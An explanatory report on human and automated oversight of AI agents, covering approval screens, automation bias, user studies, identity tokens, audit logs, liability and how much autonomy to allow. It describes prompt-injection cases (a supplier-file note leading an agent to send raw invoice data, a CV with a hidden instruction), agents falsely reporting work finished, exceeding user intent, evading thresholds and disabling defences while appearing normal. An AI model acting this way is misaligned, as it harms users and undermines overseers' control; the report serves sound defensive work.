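An approval step pauses an agent before it acts so that a person can decide whether the action goes ahead. This restores the chance a chatbot's user had to review an answer before acting on it, and it involves someone with authority the agent lacks. Many organisations depend on such supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74 per cent relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work.

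When the pump firm's manager receives a request to approve an order, she needs time to read it and enough knowledge to understand what will happen if she agrees. She also needs information that doesn't come from the agent, because a misled agent can write a misleading summary, and agents sometimes report work as finished when it isn't. The maintainer who refused an agent's malicious code had such information, because a student had tested the code. Finally, the manager must be able to refuse. An option to reject orders gives her little power if everyone blames her whenever valve housings arrive late.

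### What the approval screen shows

Even a careful reviewer can miss a harmful request if the approval screen shows only the agent's next step. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note in a supplier's file leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then ask to send it to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. The reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the file to the earlier copying step and to the user's restriction.

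Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in all.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
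| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from arranging them could be due to chance. When the harm depended on several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two screens. Half of all the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than a manager who sees one bad request a year.

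### Automation bias and alarm fatigue

Researchers studied these problems long before AI agents existed. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes Norman Mackworth's experiments of 1948 to 1950, in which people's ability to spot rare signals fell sharply within half an hour of watching. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more reliably a machine works, the less practice its supervisors get at taking over when it fails.

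Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. In a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, people with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the problems that the aid failed to flag, while people without the aid missed 3 per cent.

Alarm fatigue has a different cause. People who get frequent harmless alarms learn to ignore all of them. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, paused so often for minor faults that its operators got used to pressing a key to continue. They kept pressing it when software errors were causing massive overdoses, and so missed a chance to stop the treatment. Six patients received overdoses and three died.

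An agent can cause both problems at once, since it writes a convincing request and may do so dozens of times a day.

### How well people supervise agents

In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues had 303 people do ordinary tasks using AI agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. One agent, for example, ranked job candidates after reading a CV with a hidden instruction. With only a warning at the start, 8.6 per cent of participants noticed anything unusual, and 2.7 per cent could explain what was wrong. A constant reminder raised the share who noticed to 20 per cent, and an alert that interrupted participants when the output looked suspicious raised it to 25 per cent.

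These alerts worked best where checking was easy. With them, detection rose from 9.8 to 50 per cent when participants could check search results, but only from 9.3 to 15 per cent when they had to work out what an agent had done with their email. Some people who missed the attack took the warnings as a sign that the system was safe. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the differences in detection between warnings are less certain than the low overall detection rate.

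*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an automated replacement for these prompts to promote.

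People often don't know that they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 programmers supervise a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code which passed the automatic checks. The programmers fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed it, though part of this difference must be the time spent fixing it.

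A visible failure made the programmers more alert, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without faults came in between. The second group included just six people, so the finding needs a larger test.

Better displays can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, tested a screen that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, at 77 per cent compared with 73 per cent on the old screen. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen and 3.6 with the old one.

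### How supervision changes with experience

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. If nearly all requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which shows that they do object when asked about the work as a whole. But they may reject a plan simply because they want something else, and approving a plan doesn't protect against hostile text that the agent reads later.

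Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that, in a separate Anthropic study, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. That can be a sensible use of attention, but it works only if somebody is watching and the action is slow enough to interrupt.

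Code review shows a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. However, the agents may have improved, and the study did not directly measure the quality of their code.

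*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave them too little information. For instance, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Because the reports cover only cases where damage occurred, they don't show how often review prevented it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied artificial checking tasks and are only beginning to learn how people supervise AI in real work.

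### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an agent makes 100,000 requests a year and 50 of them are harmful. All the figures for this agent are invented. The number of harmful requests that pass is

50 × (1 − f × r × c)

where f is the share of harmful requests sent to a person, r is the share of those that the person truly reads and c is the share of harmful requests caught once read.

If the firm sends every request for approval, f is 1. The reviewers can't keep up, so they read 20 per cent of the requests and catch 90 per cent of the harmful ones they read. They stop 9 harmful requests and let 41 through.

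Now suppose that software selects 5 per cent of requests for review, including 80 per cent of the harmful ones. With only 5,000 requests to review, the reviewers read 90 per cent of them with the same skill as before. They stop about 32 harmful requests, and about 18 pass, including ten that the software did not select for review.

| Second policy, with one change | Harmful requests that pass |
|---|---|
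| No change | 18 |
| The selection contains 40% of harmful requests, not 80% | 34 |
| People read 20% of the selection, not 90% | 43 |
| People stop 76% of the harmful requests they receive, as with Hossain and colleagues' best screen | 20 |
| People stop 17%, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session | 43 |

Because the three shares multiply, halving any one of them does equal harm. But the most important assumption is that people will read carefully once they have less to read. Without it, the second policy does slightly worse than the first. At 33 seconds each, the median time with Hossain and colleagues' best screen, 100,000 requests would take about 920 hours and 5,000 would take 46, so careful reading at least becomes possible with the smaller number. People wouldn't necessarily read carefully, though, since Anthropic's testers had a low detection rate even early on.

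Human approval also depends on selecting the right work for people to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent.

Human approval can also block harmless requests. Volunteers using the best screen refused about 14 per cent of them. At that rate, reviewers of the 5,000 selected requests would refuse around 700 harmless ones a year, although people who rarely see a bad request would probably refuse fewer.

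### Is human approval a fallacy at machine speed?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action before an agent takes it. Their examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A request to delete logs should wait in quarantine until someone reviews it.

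Steve Tidwell, a threat management director in the aerospace and defence industry, calls reliance on a human in the loop "a dangerous fallacy" in fast-moving systems. In Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, he argues that nobody can audit reasoning at machine speed, so reviewers approve actions they haven't properly checked, which slows the work and creates false confidence. He believes a security strategy has already failed if it depends on someone spotting a 0.05 mm deviation in a 10,000-line log. He wants people to stop reviewing individual transactions and instead audit the rules that govern agents.

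Tidwell is right that people struggle to spot a tiny anomaly in a log, and the user studies support his concern that they approve requests without properly checking them. But deciding whether to pay a new supplier is a different task. The pump firm makes few large payments, and each can wait an hour for approval. The agencies also acknowledge that agents can outpace human monitoring, and under Tidwell's own scheme, a supervisor confirms an agent's authority when it attempts something unusual. They therefore disagree mostly about how many actions a person should have to approve.

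Auditing rules also has limits. In the invoice example, a rule that checked only the tool and the recipient would have let the file through. To block it, someone would have had to think of a rule about where the file's contents came from, and rules written in advance will miss some combinations.

### Approval by risk, automated reviewers and undo periods

The agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, then choosing safeguards to match. They suggest that several agents approve moderate-risk actions and that a person also approve high-risk ones. This saves people's attention for the requests that need it, but it works badly if each action is assessed separately. If the pump firm requires approval only for orders of €500 or more, an attacker could get the agent to place twenty orders for €499 each. To prevent this, the firm would need to apply the threshold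 to the combined value of each supplier's orders.

Checking a random sample of the unselected requests would reveal little about how well the software selects requests. In the illustrative calculation, a 1 per cent sample would contain 950 requests and, on average, 0.1 harmful ones. The firm would learn more by planting harmless test requests that look dangerous, much as Anthropic did, and counting how many the software selects and the manager refuses. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals.

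An automated reviewer doesn't get tired. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can freely read files and edit those in its project, and a separate model reviews most other actions. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, which might contain arguments or planted instructions. In Anthropic's test, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 per cent).

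The reviewer did less well on actions that agents had actually attempted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17 per cent of 52 cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission to take the action.

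Adding human review to automated review may help less than expected. Anthropic's testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the software let through. Using both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Human review is more useful when the person has information that the software lacks, such as what a supplier said on the phone. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

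Hossain and colleagues' software tracks which data went into each file. When it could block actions on its own, one agent's harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 test runs, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. These tests used scripted attacks on small models, and the software had a full record of the agents' actions. When some records were missing, it detected fewer violations and blocked more harmless work. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending cases with missing evidence to a person, with the gap clearly marked.

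An undo period, such as the pump firm's hold on payments until the evening, gives people time to review an action, but it has to last long enough for them to find mistakes. If the accounts staff compare payments with invoices only on Fridays, the hold will usually end too soon. Holding every payment for a week would annoy suppliers, but the firm could do this only for payments to suppliers whose bank details recently changed and release the others the same evening. The longer hold would give the real supplier time to ask where its money is.

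## Accountability, standards and how much autonomy to allow

When a supplier calls to ask where its money is, the pump firm has to find out what happened and who should bear the loss. A few conversations would usually have settled this in the old purchasing office, because a named person had handled each document. Now several programs run by different companies may each have contributed a small part of the mistake.

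The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe some of the difficulties in investigating an agent's errors. Agents can create sub-agents or pass work along chains that the operator never sees, and their tools may act outside the operator's monitoring. Repeating a request may not reproduce an error, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Complete logs can be so long and repetitive that investigators struggle to find the relevant lines.

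### One wrong payment

Suppose the firm has added the accounts agent that updates supplier records at the procurement agent's request. A thief breaks into a supplier's mailbox and sends the firm new bank details. The procurement agent passes them to the accounts agent, which enters them. The manager then approves a genuine invoice for €10,400, and the bank sends the money to the thief.

| Step | What an ordinary log shows | Record the firm would need |
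|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | A message from a known supplier | The original message and the mail system's checks on the sender |
| The procurement agent reports the change | A valid request from a known agent | A link from the request to the email, the model's version and the context it had |
| The accounts agent changes the details | A permitted update | Both account numbers, whose authority the agent relied on, and whether anyone phoned the supplier |
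| The manager approves the payment | Her name and the time | What the screen showed her, including when the account number last changed |
| The payment tool instructs the bank | A payment with valid credentials | A reference to her approval, tied to this payee and this amount |

Everything in the middle column is true, and none of it looks like a theft. The records on the right lead back from the bank to the email and show that nobody with authority confirmed the new account. But a gap in any one record can break that trail. If each of the five records is complete 90 per cent of the time, and gaps occur independently, all five are complete only about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

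Even a complete trail doesn't establish who was responsible. The supplier failed to protect its mailbox, and the manager approved a payment to an account she had not checked. The most important decision was probably made earlier, when somebody allowed an agent to change bank details without a phone call. No payment log would contain that decision, so the firm also needs a record of who granted each permission and why. The agencies recommend that an organisation's policies define who is legally accountable for its agents and who owns the risk.

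### Proving who authorised an agent

When a person gives an agent her own password, as the buyer did with her private script, the log attributes the agent's actions to that person. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* says this undermines accountability, especially in finance and health care, where nobody should be able to deny a transaction afterwards. Like the cyber agencies, NIST wants each agent to have its own identity. It also wants that identity tied to the user or system that operates the agent. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) treats each agent as a distinct identity too, and proposes extending companies' existing access systems instead of replacing them.

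An identity shows which agent is asking, but not who gave it authority. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to prove both. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that already let someone give a calendar application access to their flight bookings without handing over a password. The user logs in with an identity provider, registers the agent there and signs a grant of authority. Three tokens carry the result:

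- *User's ID token:* identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
- *Agent-ID token:* identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- *Delegation token:* refers to the other two, states what the agent may do and when that permission ends, and carries the user's signature. It can also give an address where services report what the agent did.

At the pump firm, the manager could have signed a token that let the procurement agent draft orders and request payments until the end of the year. When the accounts agent received the new bank details, ordinary software could have checked the token, found no permission to change bank details and blocked the change, which would have stopped the theft. But if the manager had included that permission, the thief's request would have passed, because the token proves only that she delegated the authority, not that she wanted it used this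 way.

The limits are hard to write. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as a particular database. They prefer to enforce resource limits, because ordinary software can check them. A language model would translate the user's wishes into formal rules, and the user would review them. In their example, the user gives an agent access to a project's directories but not its financial folders, and the model writes a rule that blocks "financials2023". If the rule allowed everything else in the project, the agent could open next year's financial folder unless the user noticed the gap during review. South and colleagues leave tests of the translation to later work.

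A longer delegation chain needs more than one signed token. NIST points to a draft specification called Transaction Tokens, which would carry the original authorisation from one person or agent to the next and help ensure that it narrows along the way. NIST also warns that agents can ask people for information during a task. If a user gives the agent a password in reply, the agent can impersonate the user again, whatever tokens it holds.

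Stronger identification of agents can also reduce the privacy of the people behind them. After the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, discussed agent identity in San Francisco, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* what it would mean for the people agents act for. A supplier may need proof that the pump firm's agent can place an order of a certain size, but it doesn't need to know which buyer was at work that day. South and colleagues suggest credentials that disclose only the facts a transaction requires. These credentials also reduce the need for one identity provider to see every transaction, but the software for them is less mature than the software for OpenID Connect.

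### Registries, logs and incident reports

A firm's register of agents helps it find agents it has lost track of, but its bank and suppliers cannot consult the register. Agents that work across organisations need identities that both sides recognise. Even a single government may lack such identities. US intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that agencies had no unified system for establishing agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

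Logs need protection from the agents they describe. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and comparing agents' reports with separate system records. A common way to expose tampering is to give each entry a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its text and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone alters the record of the bank details, that entry's hash changes, and so does every later one. An auditor who kept a copy of the latest hash will see that it no longer matches. The method cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, so a false report of a phone call to the supplier would pass the auditor's check.

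Other firms can learn from incident reports, but a report that records only that "the agent paid the wrong account" is of little use to them. For investigations, the agencies recommend Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), a companion to the STPA method for threat modelling. Investigators using CAST look for causes across the whole system instead of stopping at the last component or person to act. At the pump firm, they would ask why the accounts agent trusted the procurement agent and why the approval screen did not show that the account was new. Other firms could then check their own arrangements for the same faults.

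### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

In February 2026, NIST announced an initiative aimed at leadership in international standards bodies, community-maintained open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity. NIST collected comments on agent security until 9 March and on identity until 2 April. It also planned listening sessions, starting in April, about what keeps particular industries from adopting agents.

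NIST's identity work began with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which asked how AI agents differ from other software agents, what information an agent's identity should include and which existing standards need to change. The August post answered some of these questions by arguing that most of the problems, such as shared passwords, permanent keys and overly broad access, troubled organisations long before AI agents. NIST thinks existing standards provide a starting point for fixing them. In October it published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in the series.

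*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a talk on 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses to the identity paper and describes the project to demonstrate agent identification and authorisation as still "planned". A firm deploying an agent now can therefore use established standards for logins and tokens, but has no finished NIST demonstration to copy.

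### Liability and regulation

Agency law is an old body of rules for people who act on behalf of others. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites a standard US definition of agency, in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot consent, so the definition does not literally apply to it. Kolt uses agency law mainly as a source of principles. A supplier that loses money must bring its claim against a person or a company, and the outcome will often depend on contracts and on who failed to take reasonable care.

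Kolt asks what an AI agent may do if its user tells it to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods the agent may use, when it must ask for consent, whether it may delegate work or who is liable if someone is harmed. Employers face similar questions about their employees and handle them with incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt doubts these will work well on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and act at great speed and scale. The pump firm could offer a human buyer a bonus for finding errors, but a bonus would not motivate its agent. Kolt therefore argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activity visible and assign liability.

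Lawmakers in the United States have proposed two bills in response to agents that went beyond their tasks in 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down models that endanger human life or the economy. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. Developers of the most powerful systems would also have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

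Such a power could help in a large emergency if somebody noticed the emergency in time. It would do little about a single misdirected payment, and shutting down a widely used model would also stop the agents of customers who had done nothing wrong. The Stop Rogue AI Act is closer to the problems of ordinary operators. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reports that the Act calls for national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and company networks.

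The European Union has postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties include record-keeping and human oversight. They would apply to a firm whose agent screens job applicants, but the pump firm's purchasing agent is probably not high-risk.

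Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed under a voluntary White House accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before those standards exist. The pump firm could learn more from the audits about the company behind its model, but the audits would not cover the permissions that the firm gives its agent.

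### Do not build fully autonomous agents

Specialists disagree about how much an agent should be able to do alone, even when its actions are well recorded. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much of the program's behaviour the model controls. The purchasing examples in the table are not from the paper.

| Level | What the model controls | Purchasing example |
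|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing that the program does next | Summarising a price notice |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program follows | Sorting invoices from other mail |
| Tool call | Which tool runs and with what inputs | Searching for the right contract |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to continue or stop | The pump firm's present agent |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | An agent that builds its own payment tool |

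Mitchell and colleagues would stop short of the last level of autonomy, which they define as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". Every other safeguard depends on those constraints. An agent that can write and run any code may be able to remove the constraints, and people would then have to rely on its good behaviour with no means of enforcing it. Errors also build up as the model controls more steps. Mitchell and colleagues see a better balance of benefit and risk in semi-autonomous systems, which keep many of the benefits while people retain some control. All four worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the following year.

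The argument rests on a review of research, products and news coverage, not on measured accident rates. Its autonomy scale also leaves out permissions. A coding agent that can write any code in a sealed sandbox may be less dangerous than a simple tool-calling program with access to a bank account. The ban is most convincing for agents that can use code freely and also have unrestricted access to outside systems.

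### Use agents only for low-risk tasks

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to keep agents to "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", based on how much harm a mistake could do. Until standards and testing methods mature, they want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. Their best argument is that nobody can yet measure the chance of failure well, because tests may not resemble real use and agents can behave differently when they are being tested. An organisation that doesn't know how often its agent will fail can still choose tasks where failure would do little harm. The agencies also point out that removing a low-value process altogether may be safer than giving it to an agent.

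This caution rules out useful work that agents would have done correctly. The pump firm could use its agent to sort mail and draft replies, but a €10,400 order is hardly low-risk, even with the manager's approval. The agencies do not present the limit as permanent, and they recommend "graduated autonomy" in the same guidance.

### Extend autonomy by stages

Under a staged approach, an agent starts with little access and gains more as evidence accumulates, much as new employees do. Small, reversible increases in access help show whether the agent can safely do more, at a tolerable risk. A fixed limit avoids some accidents but doesn't provide that evidence. The agencies would also reduce an agent's autonomy after failures.

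A rough calculation shows how much evidence each stage needs. Just as about 3,000 clean test runs would rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, n independent payments without a mistake put the rate below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. If a failure loses the whole payment and the limit is L, the expected loss per payment is then below

3L / n

After 300 faultless payments with a limit of €500, this is €5. To keep it at €5 with a limit of €10,400, the firm would need 6,240 faultless payments, which might take many years.

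A clean record can also be misleading. It may no longer apply once the model or its tools are updated, and an attacker can wait until the firm raises the limit. Many months of handling genuine invoices are little evidence of how the agent will respond to its first forged one, so the firm would have to include attacks in its tests before each increase in the limit.

The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive thinks a company should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. An authorised person should always be able to stop the model in the middle of a task. This rule could apply at every stage. The agencies similarly note that a compromised agent can use its legitimate access to steal data or disable defences while appearing to work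 normally.

One advantage of this approach is that companies already know how to limit insiders. They divide sensitive jobs between people, keep logs that insiders cannot edit, and withdraw access quickly. Dividing a job between two agents gives less protection, though, if both run the same model.

### Evidence that would decide between them

Researchers could test the case for a ban by comparing agents that have the same permissions and tasks but different levels of autonomy. A sharp rise in serious incidents once agents could write and run their own code, even in a well-built sandbox, would strongly support Mitchell and colleagues' argument. If harm depended mostly on permissions, banning one type of agent would leave much of the danger in place.

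The low-risk rule depends on whether organisations can recognise low-risk work in advance. Investigators could check this by taking tasks that firms had labelled low-risk and counting how many later caused serious losses. If many did, that would suggest that the rule gives less protection than intended and that firms also need tighter limits on access.

Judging the staged approach requires evidence on whether good performance at one stage predicts good performance at the next, including after a model update and against attackers who have adapted to the agent. Collecting this evidence would require operators to publish how many tasks their agents completed at each stage, how many went wrong and what permissions the agents had at the time.
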